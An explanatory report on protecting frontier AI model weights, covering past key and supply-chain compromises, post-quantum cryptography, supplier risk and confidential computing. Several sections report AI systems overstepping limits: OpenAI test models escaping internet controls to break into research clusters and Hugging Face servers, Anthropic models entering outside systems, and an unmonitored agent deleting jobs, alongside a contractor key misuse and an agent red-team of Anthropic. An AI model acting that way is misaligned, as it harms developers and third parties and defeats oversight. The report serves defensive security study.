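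These delays all happened because a forged token or certificate passes the check meant to catch forgeries, so an issuer that looks only for invalid signatures will find nothing wrong. DigiNotar ran a server that browsers used to check whether a certificate was still valid. As was standard at the time, the server approved any certificate that was not on a list of revoked ones. In one month it approved the false Google certificate more than 650,000 times, almost always for computers in Iran, and nobody at DigiNotar recognised what those requests meant.

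A better defense is for the issuer to record everything it issues and reject anything not on the record. DigiNotar's server began checking against a list of known certificates on 1 September. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended the same approach for login tokens, and Google already used it as far as possible. It loses some of the convenience of signatures, because systems that accept tokens must again consult a central record, and the Board noted that it does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. The record must also be out of the intruder's reach. DigiNotar's logs were mostly on servers the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering.

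### What revoking a key achieves

Microsoft revoked the 2016 key in late June 2023. Storm-0558 almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes with phishing emails, a good sign that the forged tokens had stopped working. Revocation also helped the investigation, because Microsoft's own systems no longer used the key and any further attempt to sign with it had to come from the intruders. But the group kept the emails it had downloaded. Microsoft also replaced other signing keys, without knowing how the first was stolen. The Board considered a theft by unknown means far more serious than one with a known cause, because the company can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness. The Board also found that the group might have taken other keys.

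Every certificate from DigiNotar's affected servers was suspect, because the intruder might have made certificates that nobody could tell from genuine ones, and the logs were too damaged for anyone to rule this out. Revoking one key could not solve the problem. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company on 3 September 2011 and put in its own director to run it. Most browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists at around the same time, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September, less than a month after the Gmail user's warning.

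Yet DigiNotar's certificates for government services stayed in force until 28 September, and most of its other remaining certificates until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept using some even after that, with extra precautions. When many services depend on an issuer, switching it off immediately also causes harm. Microsoft had similarly left its old key in place because changing keys had caused an outage.

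Some of the Board's other recommendations would limit the damage from a stolen signing key. It suggested that cloud providers change their signing keys automatically, perhaps every month, and limit some keys to a single customer. A monthly change would have made the 2016 key useless long before 2023. The Board also wanted all of a provider's services to check tokens with the same library. This should prevent misunderstandings like the mail developers', though any error in that library would then affect every service.

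For model weights, a developer's login system, key-management service and cloud provider are issuers of this kind. The login system vouches for the staff and programs that ask to read the weights, the key-management service releases the key that decrypts them, and the cloud provider may run both, possibly for several developers at once. Chip makers are also issuers when a developer relies on their signed statements about its hardware. Any of these issuers can expose the weights without storing them, because the machines that store them will release them to anyone the issuer vouches for. Changing keys every month protects weights less well than it protects email, because someone spying on a mailbox needs continuing access to read new messages, while a thief with a complete copy of a model never needs the key again. Limiting each key to a few machines would help more, since it reduces what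 a thief can reach on the first attempt.

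## When many organisations share a supplier or a cipher

Two organisations can have separate keys and trust separate issuers, yet still run the same software. If an attacker alters that software at its source or finds a flaw in it, both organisations are vulnerable, and they may not know that they share the weakness. Cryptography is the most widely shared component, because a handful of mathematical methods protect most of the world's connections and signatures.

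### The SolarWinds update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors an organisation's network and manages the devices on it. US government agencies used it widely. Intruders entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) describes how they did a trial run with test code and then, from February 2020, hid a backdoor in a file that went into Orion's regular updates. SolarWinds unknowingly sent out the backdoor with those updates.

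Reports of the number of SolarWinds victims range from about 100 to 18,000 because some count customers who might have installed the altered software and others count those hacked through it. About 33,000 of the company's more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and Krebs on Security (2020) reported its estimate that fewer than 18,000 of those might have installed the altered version. The company later said that fewer than 100 customers had been hacked through the backdoor, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reported the White House count of at least nine government agencies and about 100 companies. If about 18,000 customers installed the update, the intruders hacked fewer than one in 150 of them on either count.

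Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it. Others ran Orion on isolated networks, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. The intruders seem to have chosen their targets from the rest. CRN's *SolarWinds Hacked From Inside U.S., 100+ Orgs Compromised* reports that many of the companies they chose were technology vendors whose products could be used for further intrusions.

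A frontier developer would face a higher risk than the average customer, whose chance of a break-in was less than 1%. An intelligence service that wanted model weights and had a way into 18,000 networks would start with the few that belonged to AI developers.

The intruders may also have stopped at about a hundred because skilled people need a long time to explore a network. AI tools may now be removing that limit. In December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that suspected Chinese hackers had breached several US agencies with a tool that automates attacks and can target many organisations in quick succession. Reuters could not confirm the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

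The backdoor went unexposed for about ten months. FireEye, a security company, detected an intrusion in its own systems in November 2020 and told SolarWinds, which acknowledged the problem on 13 December. Agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

An attacker doesn't need to breach a supplier whose product already has a flaw. In early 2021, Microsoft reported that hackers were exploiting several flaws in Exchange Server, mail software that many organisations run on their own machines. The White House linked the hackers to China's Ministry of State Security. Installing Microsoft's update fixed the flaws, but the US Government Accountability Office found that it didn't stop intruders who were already inside.

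### XZ Utils and its one maintainer

SolarWinds was a company with customer contracts, whereas XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, maintained for years by a single volunteer, Lasse Collin. It comes with almost every version of Linux, the operating system that most servers run. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful corrections. Other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work, and Tan eventually became a second maintainer. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. On some systems it would have let whoever held a particular private key run commands through the program that handles remote logins.

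Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer testing database software, noticed that logins to his machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release.

By then the backdoor had reached mostly test editions of Linux. The groups that assemble Linux systems usually test new versions for months before putting them into the stable editions that most servers run, which gave Freund time to find the problem. It was also lucky that the backdoor slowed down logins. Otherwise, it might well have gone into the stable editions and from there onto a large share of the world's servers.

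Waiting a few weeks before installing new releases would have protected a company from the altered XZ Utils, but not from the altered Orion, which went unnoticed for ten months. Waiting is also risky when an update fixes a flaw that attackers already use, as the Exchange update did.

### Salesloft Drift

Some suppliers store credentials for their customers' data on their own servers, so an attacker who breaches the supplier can reach that data without installing software on the customers' machines. Drift, a service owned by Salesloft, lets businesses chat with visitors to their websites. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, using tokens that let Drift read those records without a password.

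Thieves stole these tokens and used them to copy records from many businesses between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google's security researchers counted more than 700 organisations that the thieves might have reached. Salesforce had no flaw, and it accepted the tokens because they were genuine. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

Google's researchers believed that the thieves were mainly after passwords and keys left in the records. The thieves took the text of customers' support requests from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many of the world's websites. Cloudflare searched the text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Sales records contain no model weights, but a password in an old support request can give an intruder access to a more important system. Intruders have also reached AI developers through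 outside suppliers.

### What ciphers protect

A secure connection usually begins with a public-key method such as RSA. Working out a private key from its public key requires solving a mathematical problem that is supposed to take too long to be practical. With RSA, the problem is to find the two prime factors of a very large number. The Infineon chips in Estonia's identity cards generated their primes badly, so the flaw affected only keys from those chips. A fast way to factor any such number would expose every RSA key, including those from good generators.

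A large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that today's common public-key methods rely on, though nobody has built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards institute NIST, covers the uses that have to change, including software signing, user and machine authentication, and the protocols that secure network connections.

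The protection of weights relies on digital signatures and encrypted connections. A server checks a signature before it installs new software, so someone who could forge that signature could run a program on the machines that hold the weights. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. If a developer releases the key to its weights only to machines with a satisfactory statement, a forger could make an unapproved machine look approved. Encrypted connections protect the weights, and often the key to them, as they move between data centres.

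The stored file is somewhat better protected. Developers would normally encrypt it with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Quantum computers threaten good symmetric ciphers much less, but this helps little if developers send the key over a connection that an attacker can read.

An attacker can also record an encrypted connection now and decrypt it years later. The US National Security Agency believes that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. The threat to model weights is probably smaller than the threat to diplomatic secrets, because newer models will probably have overtaken the stolen one by then, but a stolen model with a dangerous ability could still do harm.

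A developer is safe from forged signatures if it changes its signature method before attackers learn to forge them, but some hardware can't change. NSA (2026) warned in its press release of 2 December that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the parts of a device that verify everything else running on it, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A developer that buys thousands of servers this year is therefore also choosing which signatures those servers will accept until it replaces them.

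### The warnings of December 2026

The same press release urged owners of systems that handle classified information to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agency wrote that this, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, "presents a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

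On the same day it issued a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. After consulting the companies, the three offices assessed that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", according to the statement published by NSA. The press release and the joint statement conflict less than they seem to, because the press release also covers quantum computers and is meant for people who must protect secrets for a long time. The joint statement is about the present danger from AI and, read strictly, denies only that this danger is both immediate and widespread.

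Neither text named a cipher. In its detailed guidance, the agency told operators to find and remove several methods, some of them common on websites. Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that the agency did not call those methods broken, and that none of them were approved for national security systems anyway. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

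Eight companies backed the government's advice that day. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle called for organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides frontier AI, and several of the others rent computers to much of the industry. One advantage of sharing a supplier is that when a large cloud provider changes its ciphers, many of its customers get at least part of the change without doing anything.

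An executive order of June 2026 had already required US government agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for signatures, and to finish everything else by 2035. According to Soghoian, NIST now plans a faster timetable for retiring the old standards. He worries that a rushed change would cost more and could take important systems down. Microsoft had an outage while changing signing keys, which supports his concern.

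### Moving everyone to the same new ciphers

Most of the new standards are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical problem is to find the grid point closest to a given position, which is easy in two dimensions and extremely hard in several hundred. These standards use lattices with extra structure, which makes the keys smaller but could give an attacker something to exploit.

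On 30 November 2026, two days before the government's warnings, Anthropic published research on attacking lattice cryptography. Anthropic wrote that the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Outside cryptographers found it interesting but saw no threat to cryptography in use. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. As Soghoian noted, that assurance appears to cover only the published research, not the discoveries that companies disclosed privately.

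After moving to post-quantum cryptography, organisations will still depend on the same methods as one another, and cryptographers have studied the new methods for less time than the old ones. Moving is still the better choice, because a large quantum computer would break the old methods, while nobody has shown a practical attack on the new ones.

One way to reduce the risk is a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Moody and colleagues discuss hybrids for key exchange and signatures. Another way is cryptographic agility, the ability to change ciphers without rebuilding the system. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, considers it a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. Agility has to be designed in from the start, because a device needs spare memory and processing power for an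 algorithm that may not exist yet. It also adds a risk, because an attacker who can force a system back to an old cipher can exploit that cipher's weaknesses.

### Whether more suppliers are safer

The obvious remedy for dependence on one supplier is to use several. Schneier and six other security specialists argued for this in 2003, because so many of the world's computers ran Microsoft software that an attack on a single flaw could spread through most of them. Whether diversification works for model weights depends on who diversifies and which loss matters most.

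Suppose that fifty developers each need one supplier of some product, and that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising any given supplier in a year. If all fifty developers use the same one, there is a 5% chance that all of them are open to the attacker at once. If they divide themselves evenly among five suppliers that fail independently, the chance of a year in which all fifty are open drops to about one in three million. But the chance that at least one supplier fails goes up:

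1 − (1 − 0.05)^5 ≈ 23%

Each failure then compromises ten developers. In both cases, an average of two and a half developers are compromised a year, and each developer faces a 5% risk. A developer that switches to a less popular supplier mostly helps the others, so it has little commercial reason to switch.

If the worst outcome is that one thief gets every leading model, the industry should spread itself over several suppliers. But one stolen model may be enough for someone who wants to misuse it, and then the relevant risk is that at least one developer loses its weights. In this example, using different suppliers makes that more than four times as likely. The comparison somewhat overstates the added risk, because a supplier to all fifty developers would also attract more attackers.

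Within one developer, how the suppliers' products are arranged matters more than how many suppliers there are. If each of two suppliers has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, and either one's product can reach the weights, the risk rises from 5% to 9.75%. If the attacker has to get past both, it falls to 0.25%. Running two companies' monitoring programs, each with access to everything, is therefore worse than running one. Using one company's product to store the key and another's to control who may use it can be much better, provided that neither can release the key alone.

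These figures also assume all suppliers are equally good and have nothing in common. Smaller suppliers may have nobody to look for intruders, and a security team that must understand two products has less time for each. Competing products may also contain the same free library, as many Linux systems contained XZ Utils, or the same sample key, as computers from seven manufacturers did in the Binarly study. A developer can't tell whether its suppliers are independent until it knows what is inside their products. The NSA advice on ciphers also begins with an inventory of what an organisation depends on.

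## Where one compromise could reach a developer's weights

To use a model, a developer has to keep its weights in more than one place. The complete file starts on a training cluster and goes into storage. From there, copies go to internal researchers, the developer's own public service and often the services of several cloud companies. Each location exposes the weights to different people, programs and suppliers.

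Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is among the more detailed public documents on the path to a developer's weights. It describes where customers can use each of the company's models and lists ten of the controls on the weights. Developers don't normally publish how many copies of the weights exist or who can read them, so outsiders have to infer this from how large models generally run.

### Training and storage

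The weights first exist in the memory of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. No single chip holds the whole model, but the training program regularly saves a complete copy, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. A program that saves one every six hours for 90 days makes 360 copies. The early ones are of little use, and developers usually delete many of them. The last few may be nearly as good as the finished model.

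The engineers who manage a training run and the administrators who control the machines can probably reach the run's checkpoints. If the developer rents the data centre, the owner's staff also have physical access to the hardware. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, now work on some of the same systems. Anthropic wrote in February that it used Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, for research, model training and security, both with and without a human operator. An agent often works with the permissions of whoever started it, so an employee's excess permissions often pass to the agent.

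Anthropic has since had an accident of this kind, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's second such report. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, none of which were automatically monitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check. The commentary doesn't mention any access to weights. However, staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared, and an agent that copied a file would have left nothing missing for them to notice.

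Developers store finished models and the checkpoints they keep, normally as encrypted files. Every later copy comes from this storage, and a thief would find the whole model there in one place. Access depends on the developer's login system and key-management service, and on the administrators who can change the rules of either one.

Anthropic lets only approved company devices log in to systems that contain weights, and technical rules stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. This last rule would hinder a thief who tried to use a stolen token from his own computer, but it would do less against an intruder already working from an approved location.

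### Internal research

Few people need to read the weights directly, so RAND recommended interfaces that let staff use a model but make its weights hard to copy. Some researchers need more access because they study the numbers inside the model or train it further.

A developer's strongest model may exist only on the systems its researchers use. In February, none of Anthropic's internal-only models was more capable than Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. By August, the company had a stronger model that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. Keeping a model internal helps security because no copies serve customers. But researchers still have access to the remaining copies, and they work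 best when they can make and test changes quickly.

Some research versions would also be more useful to a thief than the public one, because the thief would have less of the developer's safety training to undo. Anthropic's February report, for example, covered a version of Opus 4.6 that refused fewer requests. Developers need such versions to find out what a model could do without its restraints.

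### The developer's service and its cloud partners

Customers who use a model over the internet exchange text with it but don't get its weights. The machines that produce the answers do need the weights. A large model is spread across a group of accelerators that together hold a complete copy, and a popular service runs many such groups. As RAND pointed out, a commercial service has to be online nearly all the time, which limits how far a developer can isolate these machines.

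Anthropic's February inventory lists four ways to use its main commercial models: its own service, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Its Claude Gov models, which are for national security work, run on two of Amazon's clouds for classified information. Claude Gov users need at least a Secret clearance and must work inside accredited networks, which should keep out most ordinary criminals. Anthropic did not monitor their use of the models, so it relied on others to notice misuse.

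Anthropic's inventory shows where customers can use a model, but the weights may be elsewhere, because a cloud company can sell access to a model that runs on another company's machines. Where a partner does run the model, the important questions are who holds the decryption keys and which of the partner's staff could read the weights while they are in use. The inventory doesn't include this information.

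Each partner that holds a copy of the weights adds to the risk. At the 5% annual chance of compromise used earlier for a supplier, three independent partners give a 14% chance that at least one exposes the model. A developer may have good reasons to accept this risk. Customers often want to buy from the cloud company they already use, and a single provider may not have enough accelerators. Using several partners also protects the service from outages, which people can easily mistake for protection from theft.

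Anthropic expects this exposure to grow. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company said weights are becoming harder to protect because it keeps adding computers from providers whose security is uneven, attackers are improving faster than defences, and theft becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways to access a model's abilities.

The same commentary notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models have identical weights. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation because of its skill at hacking, while Fable 5 is generally available with more filters. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have the restricted model, so Anthropic has to guard every copy of Fable 5 as carefully as it would Mythos 5.

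### What belongs to one developer and what the sector shares

RAND sorted its 38 ways of reaching model weights into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attack vectors
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access to systems
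- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence

RAND found real-world uses of the vast majority of the 38 attack vectors, and warned that strong security against one category doesn't protect an organisation from the others. It did not sort the vectors by how many developers a single successful attack could affect. The table below does so roughly, using the main things a developer has to trust.

| What the developer trusts | Internal or common | Main RAND categories |
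|---|---|---|
| Login system | Internal | Existing credentials; access control |
| Key-management service | Internal, though often a cloud company's product | Access control |
| Administrators and researchers | Internal | Human intelligence |
| Staff devices | Internal | Unauthorised code; existing credentials |
| Extra copies and old systems | Internal | Bypassing the primary security system |
| Offices and private networks | Internal | Physical access; data or networks |
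| Cloud companies | Common to the sector | Supply chain; physical access |
| Accelerator makers | Common to the sector | Supply chain |
| Server firmware | Common to the sector | Supply chain; unauthorised code |
| Widely used AI software | Common to the sector | AI-specific; supply chain |
| Data-labelling and business software vendors | Common to many developers | Supply chain |

The cloud companies are the clearest shared dependency, because a few of them serve most of the industry. Microsoft's Azure, for example, offers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. An attacker who compromised the systems that run the cloud, rather than a single customer's account, could affect several developers. Storm-0558's stolen key shows that such a compromise can happen, although the key gave access to email rather than model weights.

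Most developers train on Nvidia accelerators, and the main alternatives come from Google and Amazon, which also rent out data centres. These chips hold the weights while the model runs, and the same driver software controls huge numbers of them. Servers from different makers often share firmware suppliers, which is how one test key ended up in seven makers' products.

Developers also build on the same free software, such as PyTorch, a library for training models. RAND listed flaws in such software and deliberate tampering with it as separate AI-specific risks. These libraries often have to run on the machines that hold the weights, so they can be much closer to the weights than a program like SolarWinds' Orion, which monitored networks.

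Cloud control systems, accelerator drivers and server firmware are the shared components that deserve the most attention from the sector as a whole, because they run where the weights are. Each developer has to worry at least as much about its own login system and key-management service, because an attacker who compromises either one may be a single step from the weights of every model the developer owns.

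The specialists whom RAND consulted largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks but disagreed widely about supply chains, physical access and human intelligence. RAND included a few attack methods that had no public evidence because several experts vouched for them.

### The vendor key of April 2026

Using a model, reading a company's records and copying its weights require different kinds of access. In three incidents in 2026, outsiders or a developer's own models gained access to use a model, read company records, or both. None of these incidents provides public evidence that weights were stolen. Most public information about them comes from the companies involved, which have a reason to play down the damage but also know their own systems best. Companies may also revise their early statements, as Microsoft did about its stolen signing key.

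Developers pay outside firms to rate and label their models' answers, and those firms employ large numbers of contractors. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed after an outside tip that a few such contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a service. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the contractors had used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a limited group of customers.

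The access path was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic stated that the contractors had reached no weights or customer data and that the access ran through the vendor's environment, not Anthropic's main service.

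In April, Fortune (2026) had described what was probably the same incident, citing Bloomberg. In that account, a group that included a contractor had used Mythos Preview continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. The group had reportedly guessed where to find the model using information that other hackers took from Mercor, a training-data startup. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

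The contractors could ask the model questions, like any customer with access, until Anthropic revoked the key. They might have saved its answers for distillation, but Anthropic counts distillation as successful only if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement in high-risk skills from them.

The incident is more worrying as evidence that a developer can overlook routes to its own models. Anthropic later admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The admission concerned another failure on the same platforms, where filters against biological misuse had been off for nearly a year. A careful company had listed its models and the places that served them but left out a route that a very large number of contractors used every day. Other developers' lists probably have gaps too, and an outsider working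 from public documents will miss even more.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). No person told them to do this; they were looking for answers to the test. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

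At Hugging Face, the models ran their own code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took these figures from OpenAI's technical report and added that the models also reached production credentials and some internal data. OpenAI described the private data as limited and did not say that it included any weights. Many models on Hugging Face are public, and RAND noted that there is no benefit in guarding one copy of a model that anyone can download.

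The events inside OpenAI matter more for frontier weights, because the models gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual machines used in testing. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products, but did not say in its summary whether the models could have reached weights from that cluster. It isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and tightened access to weights more generally. Those steps don't settle the question, because a careful company would take them whether or not any weights had been at risk.

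The AI-specific category in RAND's inventory covers people who attack a model or the software around it, but has no entry for a model that breaks into systems by itself, as happened in this episode. Such a model starts inside the developer's network, whereas a human attacker would first have to get in. In this case, the model got out through a flaw in a third-party program that OpenAI ran internally to supply software packages. OpenAI has since built controls intended to prevent one compromised task or supporting service from opening access to the internet or other internal networks by itself.

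Detection was slow. An OpenAI team saw early signs in late May, but a security alert did not lead to a full investigation until 19 July. OpenAI later found that its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face if it had been running on those tests.

Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them an internal research model, had entered real outside systems during similar tests. Anthropic said it ran these tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or to customer data. If so, the separation protected the weights even though the models reached the internet. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

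### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic. In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The flaws were in programs for administration and sales. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, according to *EEUU* (Crónica Viva, 2026), a Peruvian article based on the *Washington Post*'s reporting.

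Anthropic confirmed an intrusion but described it as much less serious. It told the *Post* that the researchers had seen limited information from IT, sales and human resources, and that its source code, its model weights and users' conversations with Claude were not compromised. Its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic blocked the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws.

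Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the intrusion's implications for national security and of breaking the rules for outside researchers who report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards, according to Abdullahi.

Both accounts can be true. Cathedral showed that agents could get into a leading developer through its office software in less than a day. Nothing public suggests that the agents got close to the weights, and if Anthropic is right, the separation between its business systems and its models worked. Company records are still useful to a patient attacker because they can show who works on what, and internal messages sometimes contain passwords, as the support requests in the Salesloft Drift case did. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous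 problem for everyone.

Cathedral also told Anthropic what it had found. An intelligence service would have kept the findings secret, and might have stayed in those systems for months looking for further access. Anthropic's monitoring caught some of what the agents did when they worked quickly, which is a good sign, but a slower, more careful intruder would have been harder to notice.

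## A different key for each device, and confidential computing

A developer can encrypt its weights in storage and in transit between data centres, but a chip needs them unencrypted to run the model. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes them as too immature for frontier-scale models. Every group of machines that serves a model therefore holds its weights unencrypted, and on an ordinary server the administrator can read anything in memory.

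Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data from the machine's administrator. The processor sets aside an area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's own operating system can't read. Each protected processor also has its own secret, so a developer could in principle release its weights only to particular chips. That would extend Schneier's rule for smart cards to data centres, since a thief who broke into one chip would learn nothing that would unlock another.

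In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible work on AI security. They placed confidential computing fourth in importance and a sealed hardware module for weights eighth. Neither was in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also accounted for how difficult the work is and how much of it is already under way. Three of the report's authors work for Irregular, the new name of Pattern Labs, so the rankings are not fully independent support for the design that Pattern Labs published with Anthropic.

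### From the chip's key to the weights

The design starts with a secret inside the processor. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how AMD turns this secret into a signing key. The chip puts the secret through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse, and repeats it many times:

s(i − 1) = H(s(i))

Here s(255) is the chip's root secret and H is the hash function. Firmware with security version i gets a key made from s(i). It can calculate the keys of older versions but not newer ones. If someone breaks an old version, AMD can issue an update, and the attacker still can't sign as an updated machine.

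For attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, then uses its key to sign a statement containing that fingerprint and the chip's firmware version. The maker's certificate shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the statement also contains a fresh public key, and the matching private key never leaves the enclave.

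The enclave sends this statement to a key service, which holds the key to the weights. The service checks the signature, the maker's certificate and the fingerprint of the software. If all three pass, it sends back the weights' key, encrypted with the enclave's public key. Anyone who intercepts the reply can't decrypt it. The enclave decrypts the key, uses it to decrypt the weights and starts answering requests.

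The program in the enclave can read the weights, so it must not send them anywhere. For SL4 and SL5, RAND recommends that the program be audited and signed in advance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend a build process that gives exactly the same result each time, so that several parties can build the program separately and compare the results. Tampering with one party's build, as happened at SolarWinds, would then show up as a mismatch, unless the attacker had altered everyone's tools or the source code they all used.

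The key service is the weakest part of this arrangement if too many people can change its rules, because anyone who can edit the list of approved enclaves can in effect decrypt the weights. A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but the developer then depends on both the cloud company and its own administrator accounts. A developer can instead run the service itself, but must then build it well and connect to it over an outside network. It can also put the service inside the enclave, so that the key is created there and never leaves. Meeting RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively means using this last option, which is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

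For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. They also recommend logging each decryption and removing old enclave versions from the approved list, since the service would otherwise keep releasing the key to software with known flaws.

These protections cover a finished model that is serving users. The paper leaves out training, research and backups, though it warns that an insecure backup can defeat the scheme. It suggests destroying the unencrypted original once the encrypted version is ready, but a developer that wants to keep studying and improving the model will be reluctant to do that.

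### Extending the protection to AI accelerators

Confidential computing began on ordinary processors, but large models run mostly on accelerators. Nvidia added support for it to its accelerators with the H100. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips encrypt data passing between processor and accelerator, and between accelerators in the same protected group. In the accelerator's own memory, the weights are unencrypted and protected by access controls, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow.

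Jain and colleagues estimated that confidential computing increases delay by roughly 10–20% and wrote that most AI services run without it. One unprotected machine in a group is enough to break the protection. Developers also use several kinds of chip. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 noted that Anthropic ran its models on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's accelerators, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing. If a copy of the model is on unprotected chips, a thief can target that copy instead of attacking the protected chips.

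Attestation can also reject machines that nobody has tampered with. Some Nvidia accelerators can switch off a faulty part of their memory and keep working, but the repair changes the measurements that attestation checks. Nvidia warned that older drivers would flag such a chip as suspect. An operator with thousands of accelerators will see many false alarms like this and will be tempted to loosen the check.

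### Few proposals ask for a different weight key on each chip

Confidential computing gives each chip its own signing key, but not necessarily its own key to the weights. In the design above, the key service can release the same weight key to every enclave that passes the check. If one enclave leaks that key, a thief can use it to decrypt any copy of the encrypted file they find.

Few proposals for AI chips explicitly include a separate weight key for each device. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* comes closest, calling for accelerators with a "unique cryptographic identity". The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* summarised the aim as weights that only authorised accelerators can decrypt. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, a proposal for AI chips that enforce rules in hardware, lists encryption of exported weights among its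 policy options. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, as one of several options, keys that an accelerator generates and never releases. They also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key.

The reason is probably not the expense. A developer can encrypt the weights once and then encrypt the file's short key separately for each chip. At 50 bytes per encrypted key, 10,000 chips would need half a megabyte, while the weights take up terabytes. But every chip would then recover the same file key, so a thief who extracted it from one chip could still open the encrypted file. To avoid that, the developer would have to encrypt the whole file under a different key for every machine, or at least for every site.

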